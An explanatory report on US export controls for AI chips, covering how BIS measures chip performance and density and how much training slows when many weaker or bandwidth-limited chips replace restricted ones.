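# Can many weaker AI chips replace export-controlled ones in large training clusters?

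## What makes a chip "weaker", and what does adding many together mean?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, applies its main limits to individual chips. An exporter needs a licence for a chip above a certain performance, but generally not for one below it. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working on the same job for weeks or months. A buyer who cannot get the best chips can therefore try to compensate by using a larger number of weaker chips and better software. How well that works depends a lot on how the chips are weaker.

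### Chips, servers and clusters

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. Most of that work consists of multiply-accumulates, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia began adding Tensor Cores, special circuits for this operation, in 2017. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates.

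A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators and very fast links between them (NVLink, in Nvidia's machines). A training cluster connects many nodes over a slower network, InfiniBand or Ethernet. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that systems of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centres. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) describes Google's plan to link TPUs across several data centres into one system.

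Four properties of a chip matter in such a cluster. The first is computing speed, the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. Engineers measure it in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) or, for large numbers, TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP/s).

Memory speed is the rate at which data reach the arithmetic circuits from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside them. Slow memory leaves those circuits idle. This problem has grown over time, since Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. Two chips with very different computing speeds can therefore have nearly the same memory speed, and they will perform similarly on work limited mainly by memory speed.

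Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which happens constantly during training. Power limits how many chips an operator can run on one site. Shilov lists power and cooling among the reasons operators now spread clusters over several regions. Weaker chips make the power limit harder to meet, because doing the same amount of arithmetic with more chips will usually take more electricity.

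### How the export rules measure speed

BIS expresses computing speed as total processing performance (TPP). As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, over all the processing units on the chip. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the TFLOP/s figure on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels this out. In the rule's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. The calculation uses the chip's speed on dense arithmetic,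 not the higher speed a manufacturer can advertise when the chip skips zeros.

Nvidia rates the A100, its leading datacentre chip of 2020, at 312 dense TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, a little over the 4,800 limit BIS set in 2022.

The H100, which followed it, has a much higher TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a TechCrunch calculation that about 750 H100s, or the same number of the later H200s, have a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 16,000 per chip, or about 1,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits.

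Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export under the tighter limits. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300, Nvidia's top GPU of 2025, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best chip exportable under the rules of early 2025. These ratios imply that the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's TPP, or roughly 2,400, which is about 150 TFLOP/s at 16 bits.

The second measure in the rules is performance density:

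Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the area used to calculate density includes every logic die made with modern (non-planar) transistors, typically at 16 nanometres or below. It includes on-chip caches but not separate memory stacks. CSET treats density as a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is, since better designs and factories fit more operations into less silicon, usually with less energy per operation. BIS needed such a proxy because a low TPP limit alone would also have covered old datacentre chips and ordinary gaming cards.

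The 2023 limits for datacentre chips use both TPP and density. A chip falls into the strict category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip below these thresholds falls into a lighter category if its TPP is at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and its density is at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

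To stay under all of these limits, the H20 must keep its TPP just below 2,400 and its density below 3.2. At that TPP, the density limit requires roughly 750 square millimetres of logic or more, which is a lot of silicon for so little arithmetic. A chip can have this much area for its performance because, as CSET notes, manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, which leaves its area unchanged.

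TPP is a theoretical peak and doesn't account for memory or links between chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a separate memory limit when it opened case-by-case review of licences for China. The review covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), such as the H200.

### Three kinds of weaker chip

Chips described as "weakened" or "downgraded" are limited in different ways. The A800 and H800 have less bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s, so Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips as otherwise basically identical to the originals, except that the H800 also has reduced 64-bit arithmetic, which matters in scientific simulation but is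 not a priority in AI. An H800 therefore has the same TPP as an H100 but is at a disadvantage when it has to work with other chips. BIS dropped the link-speed criterion in 2023, which brought both chips under the controls.

The H20 is compute-limited because Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed, though its memory and links are fast. It takes between six and seven H20s to match the peak computing speed of one H100.

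Huawei's Ascend 910C is far above the TPP threshold of 4,800, since Del Sozzo and colleagues call the H200 "marginally more powerful" than the 910C in computing performance and in memory. It is still much weaker than Nvidia's best chips, such as the B300, which has more than three and a half times its TPP. Chinese buyers turn to the 910C because they cannot freely buy something better. Like buyers of H20s, they must use more chips and better networking to make up for what each chip lacks, so the 910C's results are also evidence on whether many weaker chips can replace export-controlled ones.

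The table gives dense TPP throughout. The H20 and B300 figures are calculated from the ratios above and are approximate, as is the 16,000 for the H100 and related chips.

| Chip | TPP (dense) | Number that equals one H100 in TPP | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 3.2 | Links of 600 GB/s or more |
| A800 | 4,992 | 3.2 | An A100 with links below 600 GB/s |
| H100 | about 16,000 | 1 | Links of 600 GB/s or more |
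| H800 | about 16,000 | 1 | An H100 with links below 600 GB/s |
| H20 | just under 2,400 | 6.7 | Reduced computing speed, fast memory and links |
| H200 | about 16,000 | 1 | Case-by-case licence review for China since January 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | somewhat under 16,000 | slightly more than 1 | Huawei's design, a little behind the H200 in memory too |
| B300 | about 57,000 | 0.3 | Nvidia's top GPU of 2025 |

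For developers who train in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the B300's lead may be smaller than the table shows. TPP takes the best result at any bit length, and Nvidia's newest chips support numbers shorter than 8 bits.

### Where the law adds chips together

CSET reads the BIS rules as requiring exporters to calculate TPP and performance density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board, because the regulations define an "integrated circuit" broadly enough to cover several chip packages bonded to one board. On this reading, a manufacturer can't avoid the limit by putting several small chips side by side and selling the assembly as one powerful device. Two chips with a TPP of 2,500 each on the same board would count as 5,000 and exceed the limit. According to CSET, exporters have had to calculate it this way since the first rule of October 2022.

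The rules do not add up performance across separate chips. BIS wrote in its 2023 reply to public comments that the entries for AI chips (3A090) and for computers that contain them (4A090) go by "the performance of a single chip". A computer falls under 4A090 if any one integrated circuit inside it meets the strict limit, so a server with eight chips below the limit is not covered. CSET does not discuss the common design in which eight accelerators sit on separate modules that plug into a shared baseboard, but the wording of 4A090 suggests that BIS does not sum their performance either. If it did, eight H20s would come to about 19,000, and no such server could have gone to China without a licence.

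A data hall with 10,000 H20s has a combined TPP of about 24 million, equal to that of about 1,500 H100s, yet no single item in it exceeds the 2023 limits.

Other parts of the regulations do use totals across chips. An entry for digital computers (4A003) uses a separate measure, adjusted peak performance, which BIS describes as covering "aggregate performance across multiple chips". A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 also requires licence applicants to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in the shipment. That requirement appears next to country quotas from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, most of which BIS has since rescinded, and BIS may have rescinded the requirement too.

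BIS made a much larger change on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes a new licence requirement for chips going into any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. BIS therefore does count computing at the scale of a cluster in this rule, and the limit (about 750 H100s) is low compared with the clusters that Shilov describes.

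However, the new rule has a narrower aim than a general cap on cluster size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The licence requirement applies to chips already covered by 3A090 or 4A090, so it does not affect a Chinese company that fills its own building with chips below those limits, however many it buys.

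### From a sum of chips to a working cluster

Adding up the chips' TPP gives the cluster's peak performance, which no cluster reaches. The training run has to be divided among the chips. There are four main ways to do this, and engineers usually combine them. Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the training examples, and the groups then pool the corrections they compute. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within a single layer of the network among several chips. Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different chips and passes the data from one to the next. Expert parallelism places the many sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of those sub-networks.

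All four require the chips to communicate, and a chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic. The usual measure of what remains is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak FLOP/s that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. The useful speed of a cluster is then:

Useful speed = number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU

Matching 1,000 H100s at equal MFU takes about 6,700 H20s, or some 830 servers instead of 125. If the H100 cluster runs at 40 per cent MFU and the H20 cluster at 30 per cent (both figures are hypothetical), the number of H20s rises to about 8,900. The cost rises by less than the number of chips because weaker chips are cheaper. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP per chip but 5.16 times its TPP per dollar.

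In the same calculation for H800s, any loss has to come through MFU, because an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100. A developer who can keep the slow links from holding up the arithmetic therefore needs hardly any extra chips. Software cannot make up for the H20's lower peak speed, but an H20 cluster may run at a higher MFU than the example assumes, because a chip that computes slowly and has fast memory and links spends less of its time waiting for data.

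## Why did the 2023 rule drop the link-speed criterion?

The first chip controls, issued in October 2022, exempted chips with slow links from the licence requirement for China, however fast they computed. BIS removed link speed from the test a year later. It explained the purpose of the new test, but the preamble to the 2023 rule gives no engineering argument for ignoring link speed, so part of the answer has to be inferred from how the two tests work.

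### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. The entry covered only chips with both a computing speed of at least 4,800, measured by an early form of TPP, and a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s. The speed condition had variants for different kinds of circuit, including analogue ones, and the results were added together if a chip combined several kinds.

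BIS counted the transfer rate across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, except for traffic to and from volatile memory, which includes the HBM beside an AI chip. The condition therefore applied to data exchanged with other processors and network equipment. Exporters had to use the highest rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The entry also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a speed limit that the buyer could undo in software would not have exempted a chip.

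Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could take it out of the entry by lowering just one value. For the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, that meant either cutting arithmetic performance by about 4 per cent or slowing the links to under 600 GB/s. For the H100, the first option would have meant cutting arithmetic performance by about 70 per cent, while the second would have left it unchanged.

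A small difference in link speed could determine whether a fast chip needed a licence for export to China. Chips under entry 3A090 needed one, and BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. A fast chip with links just under 600 GB/s fell instead under a lower entry, 3A991.p, which covered any chip that could do 8 trillion operations per second, however slow its links, as well as any chip with a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. BIS controlled this entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, so these chips needed licences for Iran, Syria and North Korea but generally not for China.

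### The same chips under the 2023 test

BIS published the new rule on 25 October 2023. Sorted by TPP, its limits for datacentre chips work out like this:

| TPP of the chip | Strict category (3A090.a) | Lighter category (3A090.b) | Outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | At any density | Never | Never |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Density under 1.6 |
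| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density under 3.2 |
| Under 1,600 | Never | Never | At any density |

For datacentre chips in the strict category, BIS again presumes that it will deny a licence for China. For the lighter category it created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. The exception does not cover military buyers.

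The A800 had stayed outside 3A090 because of its slower links. Under the 2023 test, its TPP alone puts it in the top row of the table, and neither slower links nor a larger die can change that. The H800 is also in the top row, with a TPP more than three times the limit.

Cutting the A800's processing performance by 4 per cent would not help either. A chip with a total processing performance just under 4,800 falls outside both categories only if its performance density is below 1.6, which requires about 3,000 square millimetres of logic, four times the minimum for an H20.

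The H20's score of just under 2,400 is below the 2022 threshold for computing speed, so its link speed would not have mattered under that test either. Under the 2023 test, it falls in the third row of the table, where its low density keeps it outside both categories.

To sell a fast chip to China under the 2022 rule, Nvidia reduced the chip's link speed and kept its arithmetic performance. The 2023 rule required Nvidia to reduce arithmetic performance instead, but let it use its fastest links and memory. BIS had stopped the bandwidth-limited chips but still allowed a compute-limited one.

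### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew on open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community to study the first year of the controls. It wrote in the preamble that it had learned that certain other chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. In its notes on the new limits, BIS said it wanted to cover chips below the 2022 thresholds that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

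It did not name the chips in either passage or give any measurements, so "nearly" could mean a loss of 2 per cent or 20.

The description fits the A800 and H800 best. A chip could fall below the 2022 thresholds because of slow links or slower arithmetic, but one with slower arithmetic would have to come close to 4,800 to be nearly comparable even with an A100. The A800 and H800 matched the A100 and H100 in AI arithmetic speed. If they also trained models nearly as well, the link-speed criterion was letting through chips about as useful as those it stopped, so there was little reason to keep it. BIS does not say so explicitly, but it is hard to see what else would justify dropping the criterion. How much slow links hurt training performance depends on the model and the software, as the next section discusses.

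BIS also wanted a simpler rule. Commenters had complained that they could not tell how to calculate the 2022 measure of computing speed, and BIS agreed that it was ambiguous. For instance, the 2022 text used the longest bit length of any input or output of an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, so a literal reading could double such a chip's score. The 2023 formula counts only the inputs to the multiplication. The ambiguity explains the new formula, but it is a weak reason for dropping the link-speed criterion, since BIS could have clarified that criterion too.

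The pressure to drop the criterion doesn't seem to have come from the public comments either. BIS received 43 comments and sorted them into 78 topics. Only one topic concerns the transfer rate, and that commenter asked how to calculate it. BIS also worked on the thresholds with its technical advisory committees, which hold some sessions in private. If anyone made a detailed engineering case against the link criterion, they may have made it in one of those sessions.

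### Could BIS have kept a limit on links?

BIS could have caught the A800 and H800 in other ways, such as lowering the limit from 600 GB/s, but it discusses none of them in the preamble. With a lower limit, Nvidia's next export model would have needed even slower links, which below some speed seriously handicap a large cluster. But BIS would have had to decide what that speed is, and it changes as developers find ways to send less data or to send it while the chips are computing.

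Another option was to change the "and" to an "or", so that a chip fell under the entry if either value was too high. This would have covered the A800 and H800 because of their arithmetic performance, just as the 2023 test does. It would also have covered chips with modest arithmetic performance and very fast links, possibly including the H20. But it could have covered chips that move a lot of data for ordinary reasons, such as those in network switches, and BIS told a commenter that it had never meant these controls to apply to telecommunications equipment.

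A narrower version would have kept the TPP limit of 4,800 for all chips and added a lower one, say 1,600, for chips with fast links. BIS built its 2023 test in much this way, but used performance density instead of link speed. The choice matters for compute-limited chips, because a density limit allows a large, slow die with fast links that a link-speed limit would have caught.

The link-speed criterion had probably also kept consumer products out of 3A090. Once BIS removed it, a gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more could fall under 3A090 even if it had no fast links to other cards. BIS therefore let exporters use the new licence exception for chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and left such chips out of 3A090 if their TPP is under 4,800. It began to separate AI accelerators from consumer products by their design and marketing instead of their link speed.

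### A contradiction in the preamble

The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed criterion, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in one of its replies to commenters that the criterion remained. A commenter had asked for a definition of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the formal name of the link-speed measure. Under Topic 21, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is the classification number of an entry on the control list) and that new technical notes would clarify how to apply it.

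The revised 3A090.a and 3A090.b set limits only on TPP and density. Elsewhere in the same preamble, BIS says it removed all of the old paragraph a, which contained the 600 GB/s condition. Exporters have to classify their chips by the text of the entry, so the reply doesn't change how the A800 or H800 is classified. The reply may have come from an earlier draft that kept the condition, but that is a guess.

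The lower entry, 3A991.p, seems to have kept a limit on the transfer rate. BIS describes only one change to that entry, in a technical note, which suggests that the 150 GB/s figure stayed in place. The limit has little bearing on large AI clusters. BIS calls the chips in that entry "low-level items", and the same rule made them eligible for an existing licence exception for consumer communication devices.

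### What performance density does about quantity

BIS said it added the density criterion to keep buyers from getting around the controls by purchasing "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones.

A hypothetical chip shows how the measure works. Suppose it has a TPP of 16,000 and 800 square millimetres of logic, which gives a density of 20. The manufacturer divides the design into eight small chips, each with a TPP of 2,000 and 100 square millimetres. Every one of them is far below 4,800, and a limit on TPP alone would let them all through. But their density is still 20, because dividing a chip into n equal parts reduces both quantities by the same factor:

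(TPP ÷ n) ÷ (area ÷ n) = TPP ÷ area

All eight therefore fall into the strict category, which at that TPP covers any chip with a density of 5.92 or more. Splitting a chip into smaller ones does not avoid a density limit, because the pieces have the same density as the whole.

The density test does not apply to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600. If a manufacturer divides a design with a TPP of about 16,000 into eleven equal parts, each has a TPP of about 1,455 and falls outside 3A090 at any density. On CSET's reading of the rules, chips on one circuit board count together, so each part would need its own board. The rule does not forbid this, but separate boards make the machine more expensive and put longer links between the parts.

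The limits leave three ways to build a cluster from datacentre chips that are outside 3A090. The table gives the minimum number of chips and total die area each would need to match the peak arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 16 million. The number of chips is 16 million divided by the TPP of each chip, and the area is 16 million divided by the performance density.

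| Chip just inside the limits | Chips needed | Area of logic needed |
|---|---|---|
| TPP under 4,800, density under 1.6 | About 3,300 | 10 square metres |
| TPP under 2,400, density under 3.2 (such as the H20) | About 6,700 | 5 square metres |
| TPP under 1,600, any density | About 10,000 | No minimum; 0.8 square metres at a density of 20 |

The density limit makes it expensive to replace stronger chips with many weaker ones. A buyer who uses H20s needs at least 5 square metres of logic, compared with 0.8 for the dense hypothetical chip, and someone has to pay to make, house and power it all. Some of that cost is lower than it looks, though, because a manufacturer can disable part of an existing large chip instead of designing a new one.

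None of the thresholds in the table limits the total computing power a buyer can assemble. BIS wrote that density "prevents" buyers from getting around the rule by buying more chips. That is true of small, dense chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, but a buyer with enough money and electricity can keep adding large, slow ones. BIS came close to conceding this when it described the lighter category as chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems. Chips just below that category are only slightly worse, so the same buyer could presumably use somewhat more of them.

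Like TPP, density does not measure memory or links. Two chips with the same TPP and die area get the same result under the 2023 test, even if one of them, when used in a cluster, spends half its time waiting for data.

### Limiting the links around a group of chips

Both rules contain one control on whole systems, which applies to certain items going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. When a commenter asked what role the interconnect plays in this definition, BIS answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in one place, joined by a high-speed network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. BIS set no minimum speed for that network, but said that computers connected over long distances through the internet do not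 count.

The thresholds are in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation, while AI training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits. Even so, BIS asked for comments on whether commercial data centres would increasingly meet the definition. An exporter of sub-threshold chips may therefore still need a licence if it knows they will go into a large enough machine.

In the same rule, BIS suggested a much stricter limit on link speed. It asked for technical proposals that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train the most capable models, and offered to exempt products with such a limit built in. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that could communicate freely with one another, but whose communication with anything outside would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others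 with a cryptographic signature, and tamperproof hardware would hold the keys.

The proposal would allow far lower transfer rates than the 2022 condition. The 2022 figure of 600 GB/s for a single chip is 300 GB/s each way if the two directions are equal. Under the proposal, 256 chips would share 1 GB/s, or about 4 MB/s each. In data-parallel training of a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of 16-bit corrections takes up 200 GB. Sending it once would take about two-thirds of a second at 300 GB/s and more than three minutes at 1 GB/s.

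BIS expected this to allow small- or medium-scale training. If the accelerators were H100s, one product would have a combined TPP of about 4.1 million, equal to about 1,700 H20s. A buyer could order many of these products but would have great trouble using them together to train a single large model.

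## What does training lose when the links between chips are slow?

A slow link lengthens training only when a chip has to wait for data. How often that happens depends on how the developer divides the work, because the four kinds of parallelism send very different amounts of data, at different times and over different links.

### What each kind of parallelism sends

In each training step, the chips pass a batch of tokens forward through the model's layers and compare its predictions with the real text. They then work backward through the layers to compute gradients, which are used to correct the model's parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the two together take about 6 operations per parameter for each token.

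In data parallelism, each copy of the model computes gradients from its own examples, and the copies then have to average them. They usually do this with an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every participant holding the sum of what all of them started with. In a common version, N chips form a ring and cut their data into N pieces. For N − 1 rounds, each chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. By then each chip holds one finished piece, and it takes another N − 1 rounds to pass the finished pieces around the ring. Every round moves 1/N of the data, so the total is:

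Data sent by each chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the data

That is 1.75 times the size of the data with 8 chips and almost exactly twice with several hundred. Adding chips to the ring therefore hardly changes how much each chip sends, although it increases the number of rounds.

Gradients at 16 bits take up 2 bytes per parameter, so a large ring sends about 4 bytes per parameter in each step. The arithmetic also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so model size cancels out:

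Communication time ÷ computation time = (2/3) × P ÷ (T × B)

Here P is the speed at which a chip computes, B is the speed of its network link in one direction, and T is the number of tokens each copy of the model processes per step. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a B of 50 GB/s for a 400-gigabit InfiniBand card. If each chip has one such card and computes at 400 TFLOP/s, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, communication takes as long as computation when each copy processes about 5,300 tokens per step. At 100,000 tokens per step, it takes only 5 per cent as long.

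Tensor parallelism demands much more of the links between chips. The chips that share a layer exchange activations, the intermediate results for each token, four times per layer in every step. The next calculation usually needs the result immediately. Developers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism inside a node, where NVLink connects the chips.

Pipeline parallelism also sends activations, but only between one group of layers and the next. In expert parallelism, each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer.

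| Kind of parallelism | What the chips send | How often | Usual links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for all parameters | Once per step | Between nodes |
| Tensor | Activations of every token, by all-reduce | Four times per layer | Within a node |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients backward | Once each way per group of layers | Between nodes |
| Expert | One copy of a token's activations per chosen expert | To the experts and back, in both passes | Within and between nodes |

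### When communication costs nothing

If a chip needs C seconds per step for computation and M seconds for communication, a step takes C + M seconds when the chip does one after the other. If it can do both at the same time, the step takes as long as the longer of the two, so communication adds no time unless M is greater than C.

Suppose that in each training step a chip computes for 10 seconds and communicates for 3. Halving the speed of its links doubles the communication time to 6 seconds. If communication and computation don't overlap, the step goes from 13 seconds to 16, an increase of 23 per cent. If communication overlaps completely with computation, the step takes 10 seconds at either link speed.

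Data parallelism overlaps communication with computation well. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layer first, so the chips can send those while they compute the gradients of earlier layers. The backward pass is two-thirds of the computation, so in the InfiniBand example about 8,000 tokens per copy of the model are enough to hide the communication.

In tensor and expert parallelism, the next calculation depends on the data in transit, so the chip needs other work to avoid sitting idle. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek provides it when running its finished models for users. The software splits the tokens into two micro-batches and computes on one while transferring data for the other. Developers can do the same in training if each micro-batch is still large enough to keep the chip busy. The overlap is rarely perfect, because communication also uses some of the chip's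 memory bandwidth and sometimes some of its processing units.

Once a training run is large enough, M exceeds C whatever the schedule. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts this threshold at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a run of at most three months with present technology. The estimate includes data movement inside each chip as well as between chips. Slower links would presumably lower the threshold.

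### Tensor parallelism with full and reduced NVLink

Nvidia cut NVLink speed from 900 GB/s on the H100 to 400 GB/s on the H800. These figures count both directions, so an H100 can send 450 GB/s and an H800 can send 200 GB/s. In a dense model, where every token uses all the parameters, tensor parallelism depends on these links more than any other way of splitting the work across chips does.

Take a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, with a width of h. The width is the number of values that represent each token between layers. A typical layer has an attention part with four matrices of h × h parameters and a feed-forward part with two matrices of h × 4h, which makes 12h² parameters. At 6 operations per parameter, training takes 72h² operations per token in each layer. If t chips share the layer and each computes at speed P:

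Computation time = 72h² ÷ (t × P)

The chips perform an all-reduce after the attention part and another after the feed-forward part, and two more in the backward pass. Each covers h values of 2 bytes per token. With a one-way link speed of B:

Communication time = 4 × 2(t − 1)/t × 2h ÷ B = 16(t − 1)h ÷ (t × B)

Dividing the second by the first gives:

Communication time ÷ computation time = (2/9) × (t − 1) × P ÷ (h × B)

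The table applies this to 8 chips that compute at 400 TFLOP/s and hide none of their communication.

| Width of the model | One-way link speed | Communication ÷ computation | Step length (computation alone = 1) | Increase from slower links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 450 GB/s | 0.084 | 1.084 | |
| 16,384 | 200 GB/s | 0.190 | 1.190 | 10% |
| 8,192 | 450 GB/s | 0.169 | 1.169 | |
| 8,192 | 200 GB/s | 0.380 | 1.380 | 18% |

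Cutting the link speed by more than half lengthens each training step by 10 per cent for the wide model and 18 per cent for the narrower one. To match 1,000 H100s, a buyer would need about 1,100 H800s for the wide model or 1,180 for the narrower one, leaving aside the extra losses of a larger cluster. Matching them with H20s would take about 6,700 chips. If the software runs half of the communication during computation, the slowdowns fall to roughly 5 and 10 per cent.

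A narrower model loses more to slow links because communication grows in proportion to the model's width, while computation grows with the square of the width. The largest dense models are usually the widest, so this loss is smallest for them.

In the formula, P is the chip's speed while it is computing, so it is higher than the average speed over the whole step. The formula leaves out the arithmetic that attention does to compare tokens with one another. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text and makes communication relatively less important. The formula also assumes that NVLink reaches its rated speed, and at 80 per cent of that speed the loss for the wide model rises from 10 to 12 per cent. But switches that do the additions themselves can cut the traffic by up to about half.

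Slow links cause larger losses when chips compute faster. If a developer switches to 8-bit calculations and P doubles to 800 TFLOP/s, but the chips still send 16-bit activations, the wide model loses 18 per cent instead of 10. If an H20 computes at 60 TFLOP/s and has links as fast as the H100's, the same formula gives a communication time of only about 1 per cent of its computation time.

### How a designer can avoid the loss

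The formula contains the factor t − 1, so a designer can make up for slower links by splitting each layer across fewer chips. Going from 8 chips to 4 reduces the factor from 7 to 3. For the wide model at 200 GB/s, communication then takes 8.1 per cent as long as computation, slightly less than with 8 chips at the full 450 GB/s.

The drawback is that each chip now holds twice as large a share of every layer. To keep within each chip's memory, the designer can double the number of pipeline stages, so that each chip handles half as many layers. Suppose one copy of a model with a width of 16,384 and 128 layers, or about 412 billion parameters, is spread across 128 chips. The original design might have 16 stages of 8 layers, with 8 chips sharing each layer. The new one has 32 stages of 4 layers, with 4 chips sharing each layer, so every chip holds as many parameters as before.

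The additional pipeline traffic is small. For a stage of L layers:

Communication time ÷ computation time = P ÷ (18 × h × L × B)

Over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, this comes to about 0.3 per cent with 8 layers per stage and 0.7 per cent with 4.

However, longer pipelines leave chips idle for longer, because the later stages wait for input at the start of a step and the earlier ones finish first. With p stages and m micro-batches, a simple schedule adds idle time equal to (p − 1)/m of the computation time. If m is 128, going from 16 to 32 stages raises this from 12 to 24 per cent, which cancels the gain from using less tensor parallelism. If m is 512, it rises only from 3 to 6 per cent.

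Giving each copy of the model many micro-batches requires a large batch. DeepSeek-V3 trained on batches of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Split into micro-batches of 8,192 tokens, a batch that size gives 512 each to only 15 copies of the model, or 1,920 chips. Using more micro-batches to reduce idle time therefore gets harder as the cluster grows, although more elaborate schedules can fill much of that time.

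Another option is sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores part of the parameters and fetches the rest of a layer shortly before using it. With 8 chips, each sends about 5.25 bytes per parameter per step, because it takes part in two rounds of fetching and one exchange of gradients, at 7/8 of 2 bytes each. At 200 GB/s, with 16,384 tokens per chip, communication takes about 11 per cent as long as computation. The order of the layers is fixed, so the chips can request each layer in advance and overlap nearly all of this communication with computation. The method works only if each chip has enough tokens to process during the transfers.

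Mixture-of-experts models leave less room for slow links because they do little arithmetic for each token they send. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and sends each token to 9 experts as about 7,000 values, using 1 byte per value on the way out and 2 on the way back. If the backward pass sends as much as the forward pass, the total is about 23 MB per token, which takes 0.46 milliseconds to send at 50 GB/s. They put the computation at 250 billion operations per token, which takes 0.63 milliseconds at 400 TFLOP/s.

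Communication would therefore take almost three-quarters as long as computation if every copy had to cross the slower network between nodes. Depending on how much of it overlaps with computation, this communication could add almost no time to a training step or nearly double it. DeepSeek had to train this model on H800s, and it put much of its engineering effort into reducing this traffic and overlapping it with computation.

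### Training over links thousands of times slower

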